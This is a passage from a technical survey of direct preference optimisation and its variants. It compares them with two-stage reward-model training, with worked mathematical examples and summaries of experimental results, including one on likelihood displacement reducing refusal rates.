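The other loss converts each policy into a pairwise preference, $\pi(y_1)/(\pi(y_1)+\pi(y_2))$, and its target is a weighted average of the reference policy's preference and people's. If people choose A 80% of the time, the reference policy prefers A 50% of the time and the weights are equal, the target is 65%. If both figures are 80%, the target is 80% whatever the weights, so training doesn't change a reference policy that already matches people's preferences. Neither loss requires sampling text from the policy during training.

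EXPO removes the implicit reward but keeps the choice model. Its ideal policy is by definition the one for which $\pi^*(y_1)/(\pi^*(y_1)+\pi^*(y_2))$ equals the human preference rate. This is the Bradley-Terry model with $\log\pi^*$ as the score, and the preference term in the first loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with $\log\pi_\theta$ as the score. If people's preferences form a cycle, no policy satisfies the definition, so the proofs of EXPO's preservation and interpolation properties do not apply.

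The theorems are also a weaker criticism of DPO than they sound, because they concern a goal that DPO wasn't designed to meet. Two-stage training maximises reward, so without a penalty it should settle on the response with the highest reward. The theorems give a developer reason to prefer EXPO if they want responses to reflect the spread of human opinion, but not if they want the most popular answer every time. On Anthropic's dialogue data and on film reviews, 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models had higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4, when trained with either EXPO loss than with DPO or IPO. That comparison tests each loss as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of removing the implicit reward.

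### Matching the distribution of preferred responses

Higuchi and Suzuki try to avoid a choice model. Their method, Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO), treats preferred and rejected responses as samples from two distributions and uses the policy to estimate the ratio between them. They prove that with enough data the policy converges to the distribution of preferred responses, whatever process produced the preferences. The ratio can become very large where rejected responses are rare, and *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) reports that this makes DDRO's training unstable. It proposes dividing the preferred distribution by a mixture of the two instead, which keeps the ratio bounded. With an equal mixture, the ratio cannot exceed 2.

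This guarantee needs no link function or scalar utility, so it covers cyclic preferences. But if the preferred responses are the winners of comparisons, their distribution depends on what the original policy tended to write as well as on what people prefer. In the earlier cycle, where that policy produced A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the winners are 60% A, 17% B and 23% C. A policy that matches this distribution perfectly still produces A most often, although people's preferences give no reason to favour it over the other two.

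## When the policy cannot express the true reward

If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with one true reward behind their choices, and comparisons are unlimited, DPO should arrive at the same policy as two-stage training. But the derivation guarantees this only if the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which a language model can't. The model uses the same parameters for all responses, so a change that makes one response more probable also alters the probabilities of many others.

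A statistical model is misspecified if its family of possible answers does not contain the true one. DPO computes its reward from the policy, so any limit on the policy also limits the rewards DPO can represent. In two-stage training, the policy's limits matter only in the second stage, after the reward model has been trained.

### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO chooses, from all the rewards that the policy class can express, the one closest to the true reward in a particular sense. For a single prompt, it minimises

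$$\sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y\succ y')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y\succ y')\big),$$

where $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares the two responses, $p^*$ is the true probability that people prefer $y$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the implicit reward predicts. If some policy in the class expresses the true reward, every term can be zero at once and the counts don't matter. If none does, the policy must get some pairs wrong, and the counts determine which.

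Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{1}{Z}\big(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1\big),\qquad Z=1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}.$$

The reference policy has $\theta=0$ and gives each response a probability of $1/3$. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. Changing $\theta$ can put A or B above C, but not both, so the policy cannot express the true reward.

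Suppose that almost all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A 73% of the time, so DPO sets the gap between them to 1. With $\beta$ at 10, $\theta$ is 0.1, and the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33. B, the best response, is now the least probable, and the expected reward has fallen from 1.00 to 0.97, even though the labels were accurate and DPO fitted them perfectly. The table shows the outcome for other mixtures of comparisons, with $\beta$ still at 10.

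| Training | A | B | C | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly A–C pairs | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| DPO, mostly A–B pairs | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| DPO, mostly B–C pairs | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
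| Two-stage, with the true reward | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

With mostly B–C pairs, the policy earns more reward than the reference policy, but not enough to offset the penalty for moving away from it. The policy therefore also scores worse than the reference policy on the objective that both methods are meant to share. Two-stage training can't score worse than the reference policy on that objective if its reward model is accurate, because it can always keep the reference policy unchanged.

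Researchers previously attributed DPO's failures to scarce data, gaps in the reference policy's coverage or the path that gradient descent takes. None of these causes applies here, because the data are unlimited, the reference policy covers every response and the loss reaches its exact minimum.

It is less clear how often large language models are in this position. Gopalan and colleagues argue that they usually are, because a model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses. But they note that a model typically has far more parameters than its dataset has comparisons. Such a model may be able to fit every recorded pair, and the counts would then not determine which pairs it fits best. The limits of the policy class would mainly affect how the model handles responses outside the dataset.

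### AuxDPO

The remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that two-stage training ignores parts of the reward that the policy can't act on. In the example, the true reward splits into two parts:

$$(1,\,2,\,0)=(-0.5,\;0.5,\;0)+(1.5,\;1.5,\;0).$$

The policy can express $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$. The remainder favours A and B equally over C. Near the reference policy, this policy class can only gain probability on A by losing the same amount on B, so the remainder has no effect on which way to move. In general, a remainder $\delta$ is harmless in this sense if

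$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]=0.$$

AuxDPO adds $\delta(y)$ to each implicit reward in the DPO loss and optimizes $\theta$ and $\delta$ together, subject to this condition. In the example, it can match all three preference probabilities with $\theta=-0.05$, close to the two-stage solution. The answer no longer depends on which pairs dominate the data, provided the data link all three responses. For large enough $\beta$, AuxDPO's optimum is provably as close as desired to that of two-stage training. The proof relies on the policy staying near the reference, so it does not cover the much smaller values of $\beta$, such as 0.1, that are common for language models.

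With a real dataset, AuxDPO learns one extra number, $\delta$, for each response and replaces the condition with a penalty on the average of $\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the data. This weakens the link to the theory. When parameters far outnumber responses, the gradients for different responses are probably linearly independent, so the average is exactly zero only if every $\delta$ is zero, which gives back DPO. The practical version can then differ from DPO only because the penalty allows a nonzero average. Separately from the theory, a free $\delta$ for each response could also help by fitting some mislabelled comparisons so that the policy doesn't have to.

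Whatever the reason, AuxDPO did better than DPO in tests on models of 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters. The team measured how often each model gave the better response in a pair the higher score, using RewardBench 2, a collection of good and bad responses, and MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, test and training data, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one. The team also checked the answers that Llama-3.1-8B generated on MMLU-Pro. After training on UltraFeedback, it got 39.3% right with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO, compared with 25.4% before training. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, it got 52.0% right with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO. The experiments did not include two-stage training, so they don't test whether AuxDPO reaches the solution it was designed to match.

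### Which approach wins under which limits

Gopalan and colleagues assume that two-stage training has an accurate reward model. In practice the reward model is limited too, and it may be much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies with up to 175 billion parameters. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches under every combination of limits on the policy and the reward model, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They judge each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

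| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the optimum? | Better approach |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | No, and both can express the same rewards | Equal |
| No | No, and one can express more than the other | Either |

One small example covers both asymmetric cases. Two responses have a true reward of 1, another has a true reward of 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3. Suppose the model is constrained to score the bad response at the average of the two good ones. People are evenly split between the good responses, which pulls those two scores together, and the constraint then forces the bad response to have the same score.

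If the constraint is on the policy, DPO stays at the reference policy however strongly people dislike the bad response. Two-stage training learns the correct reward and finds the best policy available. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that policy gives almost all its probability to one of the good responses, because under the constraint it can suppress the bad one only by favouring one good response over the other. It scores 0.89 on the stated objective, against DPO's 0.67, but loses the variety between two equally good answers. With $\beta$ above about a third, the penalty for leaving the reference policy outweighs the gain in reward, so two-stage training stays there too.

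If the reward model is constrained instead of the policy, two-stage training learns a constant reward, which leaves the policy unchanged. DPO, with an unrestricted policy, splits its probability between the two good responses and scores 0.96.

Collecting fresh comparisons does not reliably help. Online DPO trains on pairs from the current policy. Shi and colleagues constructed a case with a restricted policy in which it converges to the same poor solution as ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate the two-stage objective. When the reward model and the policy have the same limits, however, online DPO can beat both standard methods, because the new pairs give more weight in the projection to responses the policy produces.

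The policy is probably the harder of the two to get right. A reward model scores finished responses. A policy writes one token at a time, so its probability for each token has to reflect the rewards of everything that might follow. The value of a token $y_t$ that does not end the response is

$$q^*(y_t)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y_{t+1}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{q^*(y_{t+1})/\beta}\big],$$

and the value of a final token is the reward of the whole response. With $\beta$ at 1, suppose the reference policy is equally likely to follow a certain opening with an ending worth 0 or one worth 1. The opening is then worth 0.62. If the reference policy chose the better ending 90% of the time, the same opening would be worth 0.93. The reward hasn't changed, but the policy has to learn a different function, which mixes the reward with the reference policy's habits.

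DPO can also need more data as a result. Shi and colleagues analyse a two-token task in which the first token's reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward learner that favours simple explanations has a squared error of at most about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ after $n$ comparisons. DPO has to learn values that may involve every feature, and its error is at least on the order of $d/n$. DPO's bound shrinks faster as $n$ grows, so reward learning has a proven advantage only when $n$ is below roughly $d^2/(k\log d)$. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, that is about 29,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. For larger datasets, these bounds do not show which method is better.

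To test the main predictions, the team trained GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, on safety prompts, with another model supplying the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers and weakened the reward model by training little more than its last block. Two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was weak and lost when only the reward model was weak. It also lost when both were weak, which the team attributes to the reward model being the weaker of the two. The experiments confirm that the effects occur outside toy examples, but they don't show which limits matter in ordinary training, because the team created these limits deliberately.

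Shi and colleagues also use their scheme to explain why DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper's film-review experiment. They suggest that PPO's reward model was weak. That can't be the full explanation, because DPO also beat the versions of PPO that used the true reward.

### Whether a poor reference policy breaks the equivalence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the two approaches can differ even without limits on the policy. According to their main theorem, DPO and two-stage training optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every comparison satisfies

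$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

When a comparison violates this condition, the reference policy favours the rejected response so strongly that the reward can't make up the difference.

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.9, the reward gap is 1 and $\beta$ is 1. The reward multiplies the odds by 2.7, from 1:9 to about 0.3:1, so the optimal policy gives the preferred response a probability of only 0.23. Both methods have this optimum, though it may be undesirable. Two-stage training reaches it by maximising the penalised reward. DPO reaches it by fitting the rate at which people choose the preferred response, 73%, which requires an implicit reward gap of 1. Yang and colleagues' own formulas give the same log-ratio for both methods.

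The proof that the methods diverge starts from the two-stage optimum, makes the preferred response slightly more probable and shows that the DPO loss falls, but it counts only the comparisons that the preferred response won. If the implicit reward gap rises from 1 to 1.2, the loss on those comparisons falls from 0.31 to 0.26. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the other response wins 27% of the time, and the loss on those comparisons rises from 1.31 to 1.46. The average loss rises from 0.582 to 0.586, so the two-stage optimum is also DPO's optimum. This step of the proof also doesn't depend on the reference policy being poor, so the same argument would seem to disprove the equivalence even for a reference policy that gave each response a probability of one half.

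If each pair has only one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but this is the problem of unanimous votes again, which arises in both methods with any reference policy. The theorem therefore shows an effect of the KL penalty that the methods share, rather than a difference between them that depends on the reference policy.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that two-stage training would also favour the rejected response. In their view, developers can see this trade-off and correct it by changing $\beta$, whereas DPO's falling loss makes the problem hard to notice. But developers can also change $\beta$ in DPO. In the example, lowering it to 0.4 raises the preferred response's optimal probability to 0.58. A falling loss doesn't show which response is more probable, but DPO already computes both log-probabilities at every step, so developers can check.

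Training speed is a more substantial concern. As the policy moves away from a poor reference, the weight on a comparison shrinks, and it may become tiny before the preferred response becomes the more probable one. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference policy's log-ratio is −47, the weight starts at one half but is below 0.01 by the time the two responses are equally probable. A training run of ordinary length could stall before then.

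Log-ratios of this size are common. Yang and colleagues measured them for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found a standard deviation of 47, with 45.5% of pairs violating their condition at $\beta=0.1$. The reward gaps they used average only 0.02 before division by $\beta$, so this percentage mostly counts pairs in which the rejected text was more probable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.02 means that people prefer the better response only 50.5% of the time. A gap of 1 would be more realistic for a clear preference, but it would shift the log-ratio by only 10, so many pairs would probably still violate the condition.

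It isn't obvious that a good policy should make every preferred response more probable than its rival. Long responses tend to be less probable than short ones, so this requirement pushes the policy to favour short texts.

### Constrained Preference Optimization

The method that Yang and colleagues propose, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), applies that kind of pressure. It adds a bonus to the two-stage objective, $\gamma$ times the average log-ratio between preferred and rejected responses. After an approximation, this leads to the DPO loss with a margin:

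$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The paper proves that a large enough $\gamma$ makes the preferred response the more probable one in every pair. No policy can do this if the dataset contains the same pair with opposite labels. The margin also can't work as written for whole responses. A 200-token response with an average token probability of 0.5 has a probability of about $10^{-60}$, so even a small $\gamma$ would produce an extremely large margin, and any usable implementation has to rescale the margin. A second variant, which imposes a minimum log-ratio as a hard constraint, has no experimental results yet.

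In the team's tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO scored higher than SimPO and DPO on two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-controlled win rate was 26.6%, compared with 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries, it scored 32.6%, compared with 30.0% for SimPO and 28.9% for DPO.

The gap was much larger when they deliberately damaged the reference policy by first fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO's length-controlled win rate was between 15% and 17%, and CPO's was between 24% and 28%. CPO's answers were also shorter on average, as its pressure towards more probable text would suggest. This is good evidence that a bad starting point hurts DPO, but it doesn't show that DPO differs from two-stage training, which has the same penalty and which they did not run.

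Another of their tests casts doubt on the explanation for CPO's success. They trained a version of DPO that removes the violations by replacing every negative reference log-ratio with zero. Its length-controlled win rate was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. Most of CPO's lead over this version must therefore have another source, perhaps having a margin at all, which also helped SimPO.

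### When the minority's answer wins

The inequality behind this dispute had appeared two years earlier in a different form. Ethayarajh and colleagues, in their work on KTO, considered a prompt on which labellers contradict one another: a fraction $p$, more than half, prefer $y_a$, and the rest prefer $y_b$. They proved that DPO's optimal policy gives the minority's choice, $y_b$, the higher probability if

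$$p^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a\mid x)<(1-p)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $p/(1-p)$ is the exponential of the reward gap. Substituting this and taking logarithms gives the opposite of Yang and colleagues' condition. Both results apply to the earlier example, in which 73% of labellers prefer a response that the optimal policy produces 23% of the time. Training raised that response's probability from 10%, so the implicit reward still ranks it higher, but the increase was too small for it to overtake the other response.

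Ethayarajh and colleagues present the theorem as an advantage for KTO, whose update raises the majority's choice relative to the minority's when good and bad labels have equal weight. But the comparison is uneven because it compares the direction of KTO's update with DPO's final policy. DPO's updates in the example also move towards the majority's choice until they reach the optimum. KTO may well go further if training continues, because its target doesn't depend on the size of the majority. A narrow majority would then override the reference policy as readily as a large one, whereas DPO and two-stage training require a larger majority the more strongly the reference policy favours the minority's choice.

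## How implicit rewards compare with trained reward models in experiments

Training can make a preferred response much more probable but still leave it less probable than the rejected one, as in the earlier example where the preferred response's probability rises from 10% to only 23%. Researchers therefore measure DPO's success in two ways. Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, so it is relevant to what the policy will generate. Implicit reward accuracy is the share in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, and it can be compared directly with the accuracy of a trained reward model.

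### How often trained policies rank the preferred response higher

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured the ranking accuracy of publicly available chat models on samples of 1,000 comparisons from common datasets. Most scored below 60%. On one dataset, AlpacaFarm, four seven-billion-parameter models scored between 40% and 42%, which is worse than guessing. Length explains part of this, because people tend to prefer longer responses and models assign lower probability to longer text. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised the scores to 53% or 54%. Llama 2 Chat, which was trained in two stages, did no better than Zephyr and Tulu 2, which were trained with DPO, so the problem isn't specific to direct methods.

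The team also used the earlier formula for the odds under DPO's optimal policy to calculate how a perfectly trained policy would score. Without the correction for length, the median score over a range of $\beta$ values was between 93% and 99%, depending on the model. This standard is demanding because, with $\beta$ at 0.1, a three-to-one majority multiplies the reference odds by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. The gap between these scores and those of the actual policies shows that training stops far from the theoretical optimum, but not that the policies would write better if they reached it.

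Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. The loss fell steadily, mostly because the policy widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. When Pythia's validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly.

The shrinking weight on each comparison helps explain why corrections are rare. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference policy's log-probability is higher by $c$ for the rejected response than for the preferred one, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on it is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $c$ at 30, the loss must fall from 0.69 to below 0.05.

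Higher ranking accuracy doesn't always make a better policy. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge Pythia-2.8B's answers to 500 training prompts at different stages of DPO. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together while the policy was close to the reference. Further away, win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising, even though the loss on test data was still falling. Loss on held-out data is therefore an unreliable guide to when to stop training.

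### Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses

The implicit reward can also score text that other models wrote. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, notes that this requires both the policy and the reference policy, whereas a trained reward model can score text by itself.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit rewards with trained reward models using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out comparisons from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out comparisons the two were about equal, with the trained reward model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets the trained reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3%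 on average and by 7% at most.

Those datasets differed in both prompts and responses, so the team also ran experiments with Gemma-2B that varied only one of the two. For unfamiliar prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For unfamiliar responses, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback but had versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The trained reward model did better in both cases.

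Small differences in accuracy can matter when the scorer's labels feed back into training. In iterative DPO, the current policy writes new responses, a scorer picks the better and worse ones, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Lin and colleagues started from a Gemma-2B model that had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval after ordinary DPO. Two rounds of iterative DPO raised the win rate to 13.9% with a trained reward model as the scorer, but to only 11.1% with the implicit reward.

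A year later, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained both kinds of scorer from each of six models with one to eight billion parameters, using the same data and Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each scorer ordered correctly, averaged over the models and three runs of each. Guessing would give 50%.

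| Training data | Test data | Trained reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
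| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Razin and colleagues found that the implicit reward did better than the trained reward model by 10 points when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, but far worse when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. Lin and colleagues' unfamiliar datasets were mostly chat and summarisation, so the two studies don't conflict on unfamiliar data. They do disagree about familiar chat data, where Lin and colleagues found almost no difference between the two scorers and Razin and colleagues found a gap of 10.6 points. Training settings are one possible cause, because Lin and colleagues tuned the scorers separately, giving DPO a lower learning rate and twice as many passes through the data.

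### Why the implicit reward depends on exact wording

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how each scorer changes after a training step. A language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the hidden representation, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A trained reward model computes its score from this representation with one extra layer. If only that layer changes, a step on the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ changes the score of an unseen response $\bar y$ in proportion to

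$$\big\langle h(\bar y),\;h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the hidden representation and the brackets denote an inner product. A paraphrase of the preferred response has a similar $h$, so its score rises too.

The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the particular tokens in a response. Suppose a model is trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", and only the final layer, which scores each token, can change. Each training step raises the score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", but leaves the scores of "Sure" and "Never" unchanged. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" therefore change by the same factor, so their implicit rewards stay equal and don't indicate which is better. Razin and colleagues prove that this happens for any one-token responses that were absent from the training data. Under the same conditions, a trained reward model can rank these responses correctly if the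 hidden representations separate good responses from bad ones.

Implicit rewards can do worse on longer responses because words with similar meanings are alternatives for the same place in a sentence. Making one more probable makes the others less probable, so the implicit reward of a good paraphrase can fall. In a controlled test, the team trained four small models to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement, using four hand-written versions of each. The trained reward model and the implicit reward both ranked the original statements perfectly. On paraphrases, the trained reward model still scored 100%, but the implicit reward scored about 2% because it had learned the reverse of the intended preference for almost every paraphrase.

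Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn to recognise good responses without becoming much better at writing them. This contradicts an older explanation, that implicit rewards are harder to learn because the same network must learn to do both. To score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, the policy need not raise the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\delta$ and $\beta$ are equal. In that case, if the reference policy finds the right answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy could rank every correct response above every incorrect one while still finding the right answer fewer than three times in a billion.

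One experiment compared implicit rewards with a trained reward model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. Pythia-1B's implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the trained reward model's 98.0%, even though Pythia-1B didn't produce any valid routes itself.

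The team also ruled out two differences in how the scores are computed as explanations for the gap. A trained reward model normally uses only the representation of the finished response, so they tried one that used the representations of every token. They also tried an implicit reward without the reference policy. The proofs hold the hidden representations fixed, but the team trained whole networks in the experiments and still got the results that the proofs suggest. The theory explains the failures on new wording better than it explains the implicit reward's lead on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the cause of that lead an open question.

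### When the preferred response becomes less probable

During DPO training, the average log-probability of preferred responses can fall even as the loss improves. Lambert calls this one of DPO's core issues. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, such as the same answer with different spacing, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

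Earlier work had attributed the fall in the preferred answer's probability to long responses, large datasets or limits on what the model could represent. To remove these factors, the team trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on a single prompt with one-word answers. The preferred answer's probability still fell by at least 21 percentage points in every case. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. IPO gave similar results, so setting a finite target for the gap between preferred and rejected answers does not prevent the fall.

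The explanation again involves how models represent words. A word's score is the inner product of the model's hidden state with a vector for that word. When training favours "No" over "Never", it moves the hidden state in the direction of the difference between their vectors. Suppose the first coordinate of each vector represents agreement and the second represents emphasis, with "Yes" at $(1,0)$, "No" at $(-1,0)$ and "Never" at $(-1.5,0.5)$. The difference is $(0.5,-0.5)$. Moving the state by that amount lowers the score of "Never" by 1 and that of "No" by 0.5, and raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both. (Training also changes the word vectors, which this example ignores.)

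For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of which comparisons carry the most risk. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden representations at each step of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The team trained models on groups of 512 comparisons from UltraFeedback, chosen from different parts of the range of scores. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the effect.

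Displacement did the most damage in training on refusals. The team took unsafe prompts from a test set called SORRY-Bench and had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each. They marked refusals as preferred and used a small ranking model to break ties. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, much like "No" and "Never". The training was meant only to make the models refuse, but after DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

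Adding a supervised term for the preferred response, as several DPO variants do, stopped the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Training on human-labeled responses from a mixture of other models also avoided the problem. These results point to near-duplicate pairs as the main danger. They don't show that DPO usually makes models less safe, and Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following.

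### Fresh samples or an easier model to learn

Two-stage training and online versions of DPO often do better than DPO on a fixed dataset. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that this is odd, because two-stage training and DPO have the same solution, even with limited data, if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum. Neither fitting a reward model to comparisons nor sampling more text from the policy can add information about what people prefer. Ziegler and colleagues' fresh comparisons could add such information because people judged the new responses.

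To find out where the theory fails, the team trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings throughout. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and trained the policy on the summaries that the reward model ranked best and worst. GPT-4o judged the results. Starting from the same supervised model, the online version won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the lead changed little as the team varied the amount of data. The reward model could also improve a policy that had already been through DPO on the same comparisons.

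In Swamy and colleagues' experiment, the labels on fresh responses came from a reward model trained only on the old ones. This weakens the popular explanation that feedback on the policy's own responses is more useful than feedback on responses from another source, though *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that a fixed dataset can also reinforce the flaws of the model that generated it. Nearly tripling the number of training prompts made almost no difference, which suggests that the extra examples did not merely make optimisation easier.

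The team also tested other explanations. Online training still improved the DPO policy when all the data came from one supervised model, which counts against the idea that reward models help by making better use of varied data. A weaker constraint to stay close to the reference policy couldn't be the whole cause, because both versions used the same penalty. Reward models were more accurate than implicit rewards, even on familiar data, and a score based on the policy's log-probabilities without the reference policy was between the two. The three ranked in the same order when each was used to pick the best of many summaries. These results don't explain why the reward model learns more from identical data.

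Swamy and colleagues attribute the advantage of trained reward models to the generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. Like Shi and colleagues, they argue that a policy can be a more complicated function to learn than a reward. With limited data, a reward learner can find a simple rule that explains the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rules. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the data but correspond to no simple reward. With unlimited data, the advantage should disappear.

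As evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. They then looked for tasks where online training should lose its advantage over DPO. When the model had to write two-word summaries, online training improved on DPO by about one point at most. It also gave no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Computing that score requires the human-written summary, and anyone who has that summary can copy it.

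These results support the argument, but they don't rule out Razin and colleagues' explanation of the reward model's advantage. ROUGE-L rewards exact wording, so a scorer that attends to exact wording should do well on it. The two-word task separates the explanations better, because the implicit reward has trouble with unseen words even in one-word responses. Razin and colleagues accept that the generation-verification gap may help explain why two-stage policies do better. They object only to using it to explain the lower accuracy of implicit rewards, because their Hamiltonian cycle experiment contradicts that explanation.

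Fresh samples aren't enough without a good judge. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), online DPO on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model did much worse when a fine-tuned model replaced a dedicated reward model as the judge. Both judges had half a billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference.

### Preference distillation

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried to get the benefit of a separate preference model without generating new text. Their method, DP3O, first fits a preference model to the dataset, then uses its estimated probabilities in the DPO loss. If the model estimates that people prefer the winning response with probability $\hat p$, the policy's target is

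$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the original label. With $\hat p$ at 0.7 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, the target is 85%, which corresponds to an implicit reward gap of 1.7. DPO is the case in which $\alpha$ is 1, where a single label pushes the gap towards infinity.

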